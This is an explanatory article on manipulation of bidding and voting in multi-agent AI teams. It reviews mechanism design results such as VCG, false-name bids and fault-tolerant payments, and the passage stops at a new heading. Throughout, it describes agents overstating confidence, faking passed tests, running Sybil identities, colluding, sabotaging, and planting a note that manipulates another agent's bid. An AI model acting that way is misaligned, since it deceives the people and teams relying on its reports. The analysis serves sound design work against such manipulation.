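# Manipulation of internal auctions and votes in self-organizing AI agent teams

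## How AI agents share out work by bidding and voting

An AI agent is a program, now usually one that runs on a language model, that takes actions towards a goal, such as searching the web, writing and running code, or sending messages. Developers often put several agents on one job, so they need a way to decide which agent does what and whose result counts. A person can divide the work in advance, or one controlling program can assign it. In a self-organizing team, the agents decide among themselves through bids, votes or messages.

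Agent teams mostly use bidding to decide who should do a task and voting to decide which result to keep. In bidding, each agent offers a price, an estimate of its chances of success or a plan, and a fixed rule picks the winner. In voting, several agents work on the same problem, and an aggregation rule, such as majority, combines their answers into one. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues recount in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) that accuracy often rose with the number of voters in early benchmarks. Both methods depend on what agents say about themselves and one another, so an agent that says something false can win work it will do badly, earn more than it should, or change the result of a vote.

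### The contract net protocol

The basic pattern is about four decades older than today's agents. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network of computers, or nodes, with no central controller. A node with work to give away has to find a suitable idle node to do it. The first node is the manager for that task, and the second is the contractor. A node can manage one task while working as a contractor on another.

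Smith's example is a network of sensors and processors that keeps a map of vehicle traffic in an area. One processing node, number 25, needs signal data but has no sensors of its own.

1. Node 25 broadcasts an announcement. It contains a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet (it has a sensor and stands in area A), the details every bid must give, and a deadline.
2. Each node that hears the announcement checks itself against the conditions. Idle nodes that qualify rank the announcements they have heard, here by distance to the manager, and bid on the nearest just before its deadline. The bid gives the node's position and the name and type of each of its sensors.
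3. The manager ranks the bids and makes an award. It may do so as soon as a satisfactory bid comes in. Node 42's bid lists three sensors, and node 25 gives it the job with instructions to use two of them.
4. The contractor reports its results, in instalments or all at the end. It can also split the task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager in turn.

The bid in this example contains no price, only the node's description of itself, which the manager acts on without checking. Nodes also judge their own eligibility. When a manager receives no bids and asks why, they answer "busy", "ineligible" or "low ranking", and the manager doesn't check these answers either. The lack of checks was deliberate, because Smith was writing about cooperative problem solving, where no node gains anything by lying. If a manager notices that a contractor has stopped working, it announces the task again,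 but the protocol has no step that would catch a working contractor that claims sensors it lacks.

FIPA, a standards body for software agents, later adopted the protocol. Language models changed the second step most, because a language model has to judge whether it can do a task, while a sensor node can check a list of its equipment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes bidding in such teams as self-assessment, in which each model returns a confidence report stating the probability that its own work will succeed. The guide adds that models often overestimate themselves and recommends that bids also include a track record.

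Several current designs keep the basic procedure but change what goes into the bid. *Agora* (2026) scores each agent on its corrected confidence minus its cost. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), agents buy a half-finished task, work on it and resell it to the next bidder.

### SALE: plans as bids

*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate descendant called SALE, short for Strategy Auctions for Workload Efficiency, which is designed to save money. Small models are cheaper than large ones and do nearly as well on easy tasks, but fall far behind on hard ones, so the team needs a way to match each task to a model. The main experiments used four sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model family from Alibaba, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Prices ranged from $0.05 to $0.36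 per million tokens, the word fragments that providers bill for.

Each agent bids by writing a short plan for the task. SALE then estimates a cost and a value for every plan:

C = a × p × L

V = b × H + Σ cⱼ × sⱼ

Here p is the agent's price per token and L is the length of its plan, which the designers include because they reason that long plans tend to lead to long, expensive runs. H is the plan's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its wording was to the model that wrote it. The designers treat it as a rough sign of content. Each sⱼ is a score from 0 to 5 that juror j gives the plan. The jury is all the agents in the pool, including the one whose plan is being judged. The researchers tuned the weights a, b and cⱼ on training tasks. The task goes to the agent with the lowest C − V.

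Agents cheaper than this provisional winner then get a second try. Each sees pairs of losing and winning plans from similar past tasks, rewrites its plan, and takes the job if the new plan scores better than the provisional winner's.

Across 753 search and coding tasks, SALE solved 67.3% of the search tasks on the first attempt, compared with 63.8% for the largest model alone. On the coding tasks, SALE solved 61.1% and the largest model solved 58.4%. The price per million tokens fell by 42% on search and 25% on coding. The auction added less than 1% to the computing bill.

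Alazraki and colleagues also tested the jury with some of its scores removed. Without the bidders' scores for their own plans, success fell to 64.1% on search and 58.8% on coding, about the level of the largest model working alone. Without the scores from other agents, coding success dropped to 48.7%, and the team solved only 5.6% of the hardest search tasks, less than half the largest model's rate. Spending also fell sharply, which the researchers attribute to small models being more confident when they grade themselves. A bidder's score for its own plan is therefore informative, provided that other agents also score the plan.

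No agent in these runs was trying to cheat, and winning brought only the task itself. But an agent with an incentive to win could give its own plan a five, deliberately submit a short plan for a long job, or learn what jurors prefer. The rewriting step already teaches something close to the last of these. Access to past auctions raised jury scores for the rewritten plans by roughly 0.3 points, and the smallest model's share of search tasks grew from 3.7% to 11.1% during the test. Success rates also rose slightly, so the plans had not merely become more attractive. Still, the correlation between jury scores and later success was only 0.36, so a plan could easily score well and then fail.

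### How well self-organizing teams work

Results are mixed on whether agents should organize themselves at all. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, ran more than 25,000 tasks with teams of 4 to 256 agents, eight language models and eight coordination protocols, and reports four of the protocols in detail. Under "Coordinator", one agent assigns roles to all the others. Under "Sequential", agents act in a fixed order, and each reads the finished work of those before it, then picks its own role or sits out. Under "Broadcast", all agents announce the role they intend to take in the first round and decide in the second. Under "Shared", all agents choose at once, seeing only a record of who did what on earlier tasks.

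A separate language model graded the solutions on a scale from 0.25 to 1. With eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, Sequential averaged 0.724, Coordinator 0.640, Broadcast 0.510 and Shared 0.503. With sixteen agents and stronger models, Sequential beat Coordinator by 12 to 14% on each of the three models tested. Agents that chose their own roles thus did better than agents under a coordinator, but only when they took turns. Broadcast and Shared, which gave agents the most freedom, scored lowest. Dochkina's explanation is that agents in the Sequential protocol see what the others have actually produced, while agents in the Shared protocol duplicate one another's roles.

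The effect of letting agents choose their own roles also depends on the strength of the model. Compared with fixed roles, self-chosen roles slightly improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's score (0.594 against 0.574) and lowered GLM-5's (0.519 against 0.574). Dochkina infers a capability threshold below which rigid structure works better. That threshold can hardly depend on the model alone, since the same GLM-5 gained 12% when it moved from the Coordinator protocol to the Sequential one. On the simplest grade of task, quality was the same with 256 agents as with 64, though about 45% of the 256 did not take part. All the tasks were synthetic, and no human graded a sample.

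However, Mieczkowski and colleagues found that teams worked more slowly when they organized themselves. They gave coding projects with twenty parts each to teams of up to five agents. The median team finished 1.36 times as fast as a single agent when the researchers assigned the parts beforehand, but only 0.88 times as fast when the agents claimed parts themselves. The self-organizing teams sent more messages, overwrote each other's files and failed a median of 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned parts. Their one advantage was that quick agents picked up work from slow ones, so the average agent waited 1.42 seconds for the slowest teammate in each round instead of 2.64.

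The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Agents in the coding teams claimed work at the same time, much as in Dochkina's Shared protocol, and did badly for similar reasons. Seeing finished work before choosing seems to help. It also creates a security risk, because a team that builds on its members' reported output also builds on false reports. Neither study included a member that misreported on purpose. Dochkina removed agents and swapped the model behind a quarter of them, and quality recovered within one round, but a missing or weaker agent is easier to work around than a deceptive one.

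### What an agent can misstate

A misreport is a bid, ballot or claim that differs from what the agent believes or prefers. For a language model "believes" is a loose word. One workable test is to compare what a model says when nothing depends on the answer with what it says when something does. The main openings are these:

| What the agent misstates | Example | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
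| Cost | It asks for more than the work costs it, or presents a long job as a short one | Who works, and what the winner earns |
| Ability | It claims a tool or skill it lacks, in a bid or in its agent card, the file in which agents describe their abilities to others under the Agent2Agent protocol | Who works |
| Confidence | It states 95% when its own estimate is 60% | Who works, and which answer wins if the rule gives confident votes more weight |
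| Preferences | It scores a rival's good plan at zero, or votes for a second choice to block a third | Which plan or answer wins |
| Identity | It bids or votes under several names | Any result that depends on a count of members or on the runner-up's bid |
| Finished work | It reports tests as passed that it never ran | Who earns, which result goes forward, and when the team stops |

An agent can also understate its ability to avoid work. In a team where members may sit out, this looks the same as an honest refusal. Some members may also collude, coordinating what they bid, report or vote against the team's goal. A single party can imitate collusion by running extra identities, known as false-name identities or Sybils, to gain bids or votes.

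An agent can do damage by preventing a decision as well as by causing a wrong one. If it stays silent, or sends one vote to half the team and the opposite vote to the rest, the team may be unable to decide anything. This attacks what computer scientists call liveness, the property that a group eventually reaches a decision.

### Error, strategy and sabotage

False bids probably come most often from honest error. *MarketBench* (2026) had six language models forecast their own success and token use on 93 software tasks. Both kinds of forecast were poor, and auctions that relied on them gave distorted results. The models were poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they stated did not match how often they succeeded. A poorly calibrated agent that reports what it believes can make a false bid without misreporting.

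In strategic misreporting, an agent may have an excellent estimate but deliberately report something else because the rule rewards it. A saboteur wants the team to fail, or to do something its owner never asked for, and will accept a loss to bring that about. A single inflated bid looks the same whether it comes from honest overoptimism, strategy or sabotage, but the remedies differ. If an agent is consistently overoptimistic, its past results show how far to discount its claims. A strategic agent that learns of the discount can inflate its next bid to match, and a saboteur may not care whether it gets paid.

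Agents on a team often have no interests of their own. Identical agents with one owner and no individual rewards have little to compete over. On teams with several owners, however, each owner profits from the contracts its agent wins. Firms have a financial reason to form these mixed teams. Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues (2025), in *COALESCE*, propose that agents hand subtasks to other companies' agents whenever that is cheaper, and they measured savings of 20.3% over 240 tasks.

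A reward for being selected can lead an agent to overstate its confidence, even when one company runs the whole team. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a model's stated confidence rose by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it was rewarded only for selection, with its answer, evidence and initial confidence held fixed. Manipulation can also come from an intruder who has taken over an agent, or from hidden instructions in a document that an agent read. Agents can also learn it in training. Gemp and colleagues trained small bidding programs on profit, and these learned how far below a task's real worth to bid. A language model rewarded in training whenever others accept its work could pick up similar habits, even if its developers did not intend it.

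Engineers faced this mixture before it arose in teams of language models. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) designed a backup service in which people store one another's files, and sorted the participating computers into three kinds. Altruistic computers follow the rules exactly. Rational ones break the rules if and only if they gain by it. Byzantine ones may do anything for any reason. A Byzantine agent is likewise a team member that may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different members. The category covers broken, misconfigured and hijacked members as well as saboteurs, and Aiyer and colleagues also include selfish members who collude. It is useful because a guarantee against Byzantine agents holds whatever their motives are.

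The backup service assumes that at most (n − 2)/3 of its n members are Byzantine, which allows three in a group of eleven. This assumption makes sense for breakdowns and break-ins, but much less for selfishness, because every member may have the same reason to cheat at once. To deal with selfishness, the designer has to change how much members gain by cheating.

Ideally, the rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. SALE's rule is not strategy-proof for agents that want the work if a bidder's score for its own plan counts in its favour. An auction in which the winning buyer pays its own bid is not strategy-proof either, since a buyer that bids the full worth of the item makes no profit. In a second-price auction, the winner trades at the best losing bid instead of its own, so its bid determines whether it wins but not the price.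 Gemp and colleagues note that honest bidding is then the best policy for an agent that considers only the current transaction.

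## Proofs about agents that misstate their costs

Economists and computer scientists have worked out when an agent gains by misstating its costs. Most of their proofs assume that each agent knows what a task would cost it and wants to maximize its profit, which is the payment it receives minus that cost. Most also do not address whether the agent can do the work well.

### One task

Suppose a team has one task to assign. The work would cost agent A 40, agent B 50 and agent C 70, and each agent knows only its own cost. The lowest bid wins.

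If the winner receives its own bid, A makes no profit by bidding its cost of 40. If it expects B to bid 50, it should bid 49 and keep 9. B and C have the same reason to bid above their costs, so A has to guess their bids and can guess wrong. If A bids 58 because it expects B to bid 60, but B bids 55, then B gets the job even though A's cost is 10 lower than B's. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes the same failure in a sale, where a buyer who values an item at $100 bids only $70 and loses to a buyer who values it at $90 and bids $80.

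In a second-price auction, the winner receives the second-lowest bid. Take any agent with true cost c, and let r be the lowest bid from any other agent. If the agent wins, it receives r.

- If r is above c, an honest bid wins and earns r − c. Any other winning bid earns exactly the same, and a bid above r throws the profit away.
- If r is below c, an honest bid loses and earns nothing. Any other losing bid also earns nothing, and a bid below r wins a job that pays less than it costs.
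- If r equals c, the agent earns nothing whether it wins or loses.

So A bids 40, receives 50 and earns 10. B could win by bidding 35, but it would receive 40 for work that costs it 50. The argument holds whatever the others bid, even if their bids are false, so the rule is strategy-proof.

### Several tasks

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, extends this idea to many tasks. Suppose there are two tasks and each agent can take at most one.

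| Agent | Cost of task 1 | Cost of task 2 | Payment if all are honest | Payment if C quotes 120 for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 60 | 115 |
| B | 50 | 55 | 65 | 120 |
| C | 70 | 65 | 0 | 0 |

VCG picks the assignment with the lowest total bid. With honest bids, A takes task 1 and B takes task 2, for a total of 95. Each winner i then receives

payment to i = (lowest total without i) − (the other agents' bids for the tasks they get)

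Without A, the cheapest choice would be B on task 1 and C on task 2, which costs 115. B's bid accounts for 55 of the chosen total, so A receives 115 − 55 = 60. Without B, the cheapest choice would be A and C at 105, so B receives 105 − 40 = 65.

An agent's profit is its payment minus its true cost. This equals the lowest total without the agent, minus the sum of its true cost and the others' bids. The agent can't change the first amount, which depends only on other agents' bids, so it does best under the assignment that minimizes the sum. VCG picks exactly that assignment if the agent bids honestly but may pick another if it lies, so honesty is best. Li (2026) points out in *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* that a designer can also add to the payment any amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own bid without affecting its incentives.

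Paying agents enough to make them report their costs honestly can cost the team more than the work is worth, though. The team in the example pays 125 for work that costs 95. If the two tasks together are worth 110 to the team, they are worth doing, but the payments leave a shortfall of 15. Zhong and Angeli (2025), in *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks*, note that VCG cannot guarantee a balanced budget. Splitting the bill among the agents doesn't solve the problem, because C's bids help determine what A and B receive. If C has to cover a third of the bill, it has a reason to bid too low. By quoting 56 instead of 65 for task 2, C would cut the bill from 125 to 107 and its own share by 6, without winning either task.

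Someone also has to compute the VCG outcome and payments, which means solving the assignment problem once with all the agents and again for each winner, with that winner left out. Zhong and Angeli distribute the optimisation among the agents, but a central authority still selects the outcome and calculates the payments. A team without a central authority would have to agree on who does this.

### What a losing agent can do for the others

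If C instead quotes 120 for both tasks, A and B win the same tasks as before, but replacing them looks more expensive. Without A, the cheapest total is now 170, so A receives 170 − 55 = 115. Without B, it is 160, so B receives 120. The team pays 235 in total instead of 125.

The proof still holds because it shows only that C can't gain by lying. C earns nothing whether or not it lies, so a small share of the extra 110 is enough to buy its help. If one owner runs both A and C, no side payment is needed. The buyer can't detect the lie from the bids alone, since 120 might be C's real cost. An outside supplier would limit the damage. If the team could have either task done elsewhere for 80, A would receive 75 and B 80, however much C asked for.

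C can also use its bids to hurt the others. The quote of 56 for task 2 cuts A's profit from 20 to 11 and B's from 10 to 1. C risks winning the task at a loss if B bids higher than expected. Zhong and Angeli criticise earlier work for overlooking such manipulation, which changes only what other agents pay or receive. They assume that agents are malicious as well as selfish. A strategy-proof rule is a weaker safeguard against such agents, because the proof shows only that an agent can't raise its own profit by lying.

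### False names

When a single task goes to the lowest bidder, who is paid the second-lowest bid, an agent rarely gains by also bidding under a false name. If A also bids as "D", the extra bid either changes nothing or lowers the second-lowest bid, which reduces A's payment. The exception is an auction with too few bidders. If A is the only interested agent and the rules require two bids, the bid it submits as "D" determines its payment.

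When an auction sells several items, a bidder can sometimes pay less by using extra names. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example with two goods. Bidder 1 values each good at 7 and the pair at 14. Bidder 2 wants only the pair and values it at 12. Under VCG, bidder 1 wins both goods and pays 12, the value bidder 2 loses. Bidder 1 could instead enter under two names, each bidding 7 for a different good. Each name would then pay 12 − 7 = 5, because VCG counts the other name's 7 as another bidder's gain. Bidder 1 would get the same goods for 10.

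The trick can also give the goods to a bidder who values them less. In Conitzer and Yokoo's example, a rival values a pair of items at $100. An agent that values the pair at $80 bids $80 for each item under a separate name, and gets both for $40 in total. An agent may also win under one name and then abandon it without paying, and that bid can still have changed the result in favour of the agent's other name. In an agent team, the equivalent would be a false member that wins a task and then stops responding.

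Yokoo and colleagues proved that no payment rule can fix this and still always give the goods to those who value them most. Readers can follow the proof with just the numbers from their example.

1. Suppose three separate bidders take part. One values only the first good, at 7, another values only the second good, also at 7, and the third values only the pair, at 12. An efficient rule sells the goods separately. Either winner would still have won with a value just above 5, so neither can pay more than about 5. Otherwise it would gain by claiming the lower value.
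2. A single bidder that values each good at 7 could pose as both of these winners. To make that pointless, the rule must charge it no more than about 10 for the pair.
3. Now take a bidder that values each good at 5.5, and so the pair at 11. An efficient rule gives the pair to the bidder that values it at 12. But by claiming 7 for each good, the first bidder gets the pair for about 10 and gains about 1. The rule was supposed to make honesty best, and it doesn't.

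VCG is safe from false names under a condition that Yokoo and colleagues call concavity. Roughly, new bidders must add less to the total value when more bidders are already present. This holds when the goods are substitutes, such as identical units that are each worth no more than the last. It can fail when goods are worth more together, which is often the reason for selling them in one auction. Tasks that share background knowledge may be worth more together, since an agent that has read a codebase for one repair can make the next one with less work.

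*False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues, 2011) studies a problem closer to agent teams, in which a buyer hires a group that can complete a job together. An agent can pretend that its work takes several workers. Suppose A can do a whole job for 40 and the only alternative costs 50. Under VCG, A receives 50. If A instead enters as two workers, each bidding 20 for half the job, the buyer needs both, so each receives 50 − 20 = 30 and A collects 60. If both bid zero, each receives 50 and A collects 100.

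Iwasaki and colleagues designed a rule that doubles a group's total bid for every member beyond the first, which removes the gain. A can then get no more than 50 by splitting in two. But the rule also puts real groups at a disadvantage, since an honest team of three that asks for 30 in total counts as 120 and loses to a single agent that asks for 119. With n possible workers, payments can reach about 2ⁿ times a benchmark based on competitive prices, and the researchers proved that every false-name-proof rule for this problem has a worst case of that order. They also propose a rule with a price limit fixed in advance, which protects against false names even when agents control several parts of the job but sometimes hires nobody.

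### Finishing all the work early

VCG minimises total cost, but a team may care more about the makespan, the time at which the last task is finished. In 1999, Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen asked how short a truthful rule can make the makespan when only the agents know how long each task would take them, and each counts its working time as its cost.

VCG can make a team finish much later than necessary. In an example adapted from Li, a team of ten agents has ten tasks. One agent needs 60 minutes per task, and the other nine need 66. VCG gives all ten tasks to the fastest agent, which takes ten hours, but the team would finish in 66 minutes if each agent did one task. As the difference in speed shrinks, VCG's makespan approaches ten times the shortest possible, or n times for n agents with n tasks.

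Nisan and Ronen also proved that no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee better than twice the shortest makespan, even with two agents, as *A New Lower Bound for Deterministic Truthful Scheduling* (2020) recounts. Their argument relies on the fact that a truthful rule must give an agent the same tasks if it becomes faster at those tasks and slower at the others. When the other agents' bids are fixed, the agent's payment can depend only on which tasks it gets, since otherwise it could misreport its speeds to be paid more for the same tasks. Its original tasks were already its most profitable choice, and the change makes them even more profitable relative to any alternative.

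Agents A and B have four tasks, each of which takes either agent an hour. If the rule gives all four to one agent, the work takes four hours instead of two. If it gives each agent two, A could become almost instant at its own tasks and a minute slower at B's. The rule can't reassign anything, so B still works for two hours, although they would finish in about one if A took over one of B's tasks. If the split is three to one and each agent becomes almost instant at one of its own tasks, the busier agent still has two hours of work, which the pair could share and finish in about one.

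Nisan and Ronen conjectured that the true limit is n, which would mean that no deterministic truthful rule has a better guarantee than VCG. For two decades, researchers could prove only weaker lower bounds, first small constants (2.41 and eventually 3) and then one that grew roughly with the square root of n. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) proved the conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*. In the cases they use, one central agent shares a task with each of the n − 1 others, and nobody else can do those tasks in reasonable time. For any truthful rule with a bounded ratio, there are working times for which the central agent gets all the shared tasks, although the others could have done them in parallel. This makes the makespan about n − 1 times too long, and adding a task that only the central agent can do brings the ratio to n. The bound holds however much computing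 power the rule uses.

Randomness can roughly halve the loss. Li proved that with n agents, where n is at least seven, the best possible ratio is (n + 1)/2 if honesty only has to maximise an agent's expected profit. Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026) prove the same lower limit by a different method in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*. Li's proof again uses a central agent that shares a one-hour task with each of the others and has one task of its own. Li shows that no truthful rule can do better in this case than one that assigns each task separately, which in effect tosses a coin for each shared task. The central agent's expected workload is then one hour for its own task plus (n − 1)/2 hours for shared tasks. With ten agents that is 5.5 hours, although the team could finish all the tasks in one hour.

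These ratios describe the worst case and depend on agents having different strengths that only they know. If task sizes are public and agents differ only in overall speed, a truthful rule can achieve the shortest makespan exactly. A team that runs one model on faster and slower hardware may come close to meeting these conditions, but a team of specialists does not.

### Hidden and invented tasks

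Agents can also trade work without money. Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994), in *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation*, imagined software on people's home computers dealing with other people's software, for example to set up a meeting. In their model, each agent starts with its own tasks, and two agents look for a redistribution that saves work for both. An agent can lie by hiding a task or inventing one. An invented task is called a phantom if it doesn't exist and a decoy if the agent can produce it on demand.

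Suppose two agents each have one parcel for the east of town, an 8 km round trip, and one for the west, a 6 km round trip. Each would drive 14 km alone. They agree to choose the division that maximises the product of their savings and to toss a coin if there is a tie. If both are honest, one drives east and the other west, and each expects to drive 7 km. If the first agent hides its western parcel, it appears to need only 8 km alone, so driving east would save it nothing. The rule therefore sends it west with the other agent's parcel, and it delivers its hidden parcel on the same trip, driving 6 km for certain.

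All-or-nothing deals remove this gain. One agent does everything, and a lottery picks that agent, with the odds set so that both expect to save the same amount. With honest lists, each agent has a 50% chance of driving 14 km, and again expects to drive 7. If the first agent hides its western parcel, its chance of doing the full round falls to 2/7, but it must still deliver the hidden parcel itself whenever the other agent makes the round. Its expected distance therefore rises to about 8.3 km.

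Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *A Domain Theory for Task Oriented Negotiation* proves that, with all-or-nothing deals, an agent can't gain by lying in any concave domain, where an extra task adds no more work to a long list than to a shorter list contained in it. In the wider class of subadditive domains, where doing two lists together never takes more work than doing them separately, agents can often gain by declaring decoy tasks.

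For example, three roads of 4 km each connect a depot to a town. The first agent has a delivery in the town, which takes 8 km. The second has one delivery 1 km out on the first road and another 1 km out on the second, which takes 4 km. One agent can do everything in 8 km by driving out on one of these roads and back on the other, which saves 4 km. To split the saving equally, the lottery gives the first agent a 75% chance of making the round, so it expects to drive 6 km. Suppose the first agent now invents a parcel for an address 1 km out on the third road. The parcel adds nothing to its own trip, since it could drive out that way, but it lengthens the combined round to 10 km. The saving then appears to be only 2 km, and the first agent's chance of making the round falls to 70%. If the lottery picks the first agent, it skips the decoy and drives 8 km, so it now expects to drive 5.6 km. If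 the lottery picks the second agent, the first has to produce a parcel for the other to deliver.

Language models could produce decoys easily, since an agent can write a plausible extra test or review in seconds and a teammate may have no easy way to tell whether anybody needed it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, stress that the rules of interaction matter most when different people design the machines independently. That is also when one agent is least able to check another's list.

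### What a payment means to a language model

The auction proofs make the standard assumption that an agent tries to maximize its payment minus its cost, which *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) also states. If the money goes to the agent's owner, the assumption describes the owner, and the model only bids on the owner's behalf. A profit-seeking owner in a VCG auction without collusion would want the model to bid honestly, so a false bid would be a malfunction.

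If the payment consists of credits for buying later tasks, the proofs apply less directly, because a bidder with a limited budget can sometimes gain by lying under VCG, and profit in one auction changes what the agent can buy in the next. If the payment is only a number in the prompt, its effect depends on the model's instructions and training. A model trained on profit may behave like the agent in the proofs, while another may ignore the number or copy the style of bids it has read about. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) and *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) both found that truthfulness under strategy-proof rules depends on the model, and the second found that it also depends on the prompt.

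Even when agents bid honestly, VCG picks the right one only if they know their own costs, and the models in *MarketBench* forecast their token use poorly.

### Do prompt-dependent preferences break VCG?

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, argues that VCG fails in principle for language models. The same model can rank outcomes differently under different prompts, so it has no single set of preferences to report. Guo's theorem states that for any payment scheme, there is some combination of prompts under which honest reporting is not a dominant strategy for at least one agent.

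In the proof, an agent's prompt makes it prefer outcome a to outcome a′, while another prompt would make it prefer a′. Guo has the agent report the preferences it would have under the other prompt, chooses suitable preferences for everyone else, and calculates that the agent profits from the lie.

That calculation contains a sign error. In the formula that Yokoo and colleagues give, VCG adds to the agent's own value the difference between the others' total value with the agent present and their total value without it. This difference is usually negative, so the agent pays. Guo subtracts the difference instead of adding it. In a sale of one item, the winner would then receive both the item and the amount of the second-highest bid in cash. Honesty would fail under this rule, which is different from VCG.

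With the correct sign, the agent never gains by lying. Let D be the amount by which the agent truly prefers a to a′, and α the amount by which the others together prefer a to a′. Switching to a′ changes the agent's profit by −D − α, where Guo has α − D. VCG chose a when everyone was honest, so a has at least as much total value as a′, and D + α is at least zero. In Guo's construction α is slightly larger than D, so the agent would lose more than 2D.

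The proof doesn't need the second prompt either. The agent has the same prompt throughout, so its preferences are fixed for this auction and the ordinary VCG proof applies. The second prompt only supplies one of the many false reports the agent could have made anyway.

Guo's premise is still reasonable, since prompts do change what models appear to want. It is less clear how often a change of prompt reverses a model's choice. In Guo's own estimates for four models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, such reversals account for an error rate of only 1.5 to 3.1%. Reports of costs in tokens or money can also be checked against external facts. Guo's main example is harder to check, because it concerns an assistant that interprets regulations for a bank, its regulator and its auditors, and no external measurement shows which interpretation the model really prefers.

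A team can choose the wrong agent, even if that agent bid honestly, when the agent's prompt changes between the bid and the work. For example, an agent might bid 40 under instructions to be quick, win at a price of 50, and then do the work at a cost of 65 under instructions to be thorough.

Guo recommends rules that are obviously strategy-proof, meaning that at every decision the worst result of acting honestly is at least as good as the best result of deviating. A falling-price auction, in which the offer for a task drops step by step, has this property. Each agent stays in until the offer reaches its cost. In the one-task example, C leaves at 70, B leaves at 50, and A gets the job for 50, as in the second-price auction. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, on the grounds that a bidder can see at each step why honesty is safe. This argument for such auctions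 doesn't depend on Guo's theorem.

A simpler auction doesn't help if one agent can write into another's prompt. Suppose agent A leaves a note in a shared file that persuades agent B to bid 90 instead of its true cost of 50. A still bids its own true cost of 40, but is now paid 70, which is agent C's bid, instead of 50. The second-price rule is still strategy-proof, because A could not have gained by changing its own bid.

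## Proofs about agents that overstate their abilities

An agent that understates its cost in a second-price auction risks winning work at a loss, but when an agent overstates its ability, the team bears the risk of failed work. *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2002) explains that an agent's cost affects only which outcomes it prefers, while its ability affects the outcome itself. A designer therefore can't simply add a question about ability to a VCG auction.

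### Paying for claims

Suppose a task is worth 100 to the team if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Each agent bears its cost either way.

| Agent | Chance of success | Cost | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 30 | 90 − 30 = 60 |
| B | 0.6 | 10 | 60 − 10 = 50 |

A should get the task. The obvious extension of the second-price auction asks both agents for their cost and their chance of success, picks the higher claimed surplus, and pays the winner

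payment = 100 × (winner's claimed chance) − (best rival's claimed surplus)

If both agents are honest, A receives 90 − 50 = 40 and makes a profit of 10. But if B claims a chance of 0.95, its claimed surplus rises to 85, so B wins, receives 95 − 60 = 35 and makes a profit of 25. The team then keeps 25 on average instead of 50. B would have earned even more by claiming it was certain to succeed.

Agents can still overstate their abilities when the payment doesn't depend on the winner's claim. Porter and colleagues consider agents that have no costs and compete for a fixed fee, which the winner receives only if it succeeds. Every agent then claims to be certain of success, because winning can't hurt it. The same happens under any rule that never makes an agent pay.

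### Paying for results

Porter and colleagues base the payment on whether the work succeeds instead of on the claimed chance of success. The winner receives 100 minus the best rival's claimed surplus if the work succeeds, and pays the team that surplus if it fails.

- Honest A receives 50 if it succeeds and pays 50 if it fails. On average it receives 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50 = 40, which leaves a profit of 10 after its cost.
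- If B wins by claiming 0.95, it receives 40 if it succeeds and pays 60 if it fails. On average it receives 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0, so it loses its cost of 10.

In general, the winner's expected profit is its true expected surplus minus the best rival's claimed surplus. As in a second-price auction, an agent's own claims affect only whether it wins, so honesty maximizes its expected profit whatever the others claim. An honest agent can still lose money on a single job.

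The winner in effect buys the job. A pays the team 50 for the right to collect 100 if it succeeds, so the team ends up with 50 whether or not A succeeds. An agent that skips the work to save its cost also bears the loss itself. Porter and colleagues leave malicious agents to future work, but even a saboteur would have to compensate the team for the lost task, though not for any further damage.

Porter and colleagues call this approach fault-tolerant mechanism design and developed it further in *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (2008). It works only if the team can tell whether the work succeeded and agents can bear losses. If B has no money to pay a fine, it earns 0.6 × 40 − 10 = 14 on average by lying, and the team keeps only 36. A deposit that covers the fine would restore B's incentive to tell the truth, but the fines can be very large. Porter and colleagues note that a designer who can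 check agents' costs after the work could scale the payments down.

The rule extends to several tasks if their values add up, but the team can pay out more than the work is worth if the tasks have value only together. Suppose a report is worth 100 with a chart and nothing without one, and only one agent can write the text and only one other can draw the chart. Losing either agent would reduce the value from 100 to 0, so each can collect close to 100, for a total of nearly 200.

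Another problem arises when one task depends on another. In an example from a proof by Porter and colleagues, a product worth 5 needs two steps. Agent 1 can do the first step at a cost of 2 and the second at a cost of 1. Agent 2 claims that it can do the first step for 1, but it always fails. If agent 1 is honest, agent 2 gets the first step, and agent 1 can't start the second because the first is never finished. Agent 1 would do better to claim that the first step costs it nothing and the second costs 4. It would then get both steps and be paid at least 4, while its true cost is 3. Porter and colleagues prove that with such dependencies no rule can at once choose the best assignment, make honesty best whatever others do, and spare both the agents and the buyer an expected loss. They offer a weaker rule under which honesty is best for each agent if all the others are honest. Agent teams often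 pass work from one member to the next, so the weaker guarantee is the relevant one for them.

### Asking agents about each other

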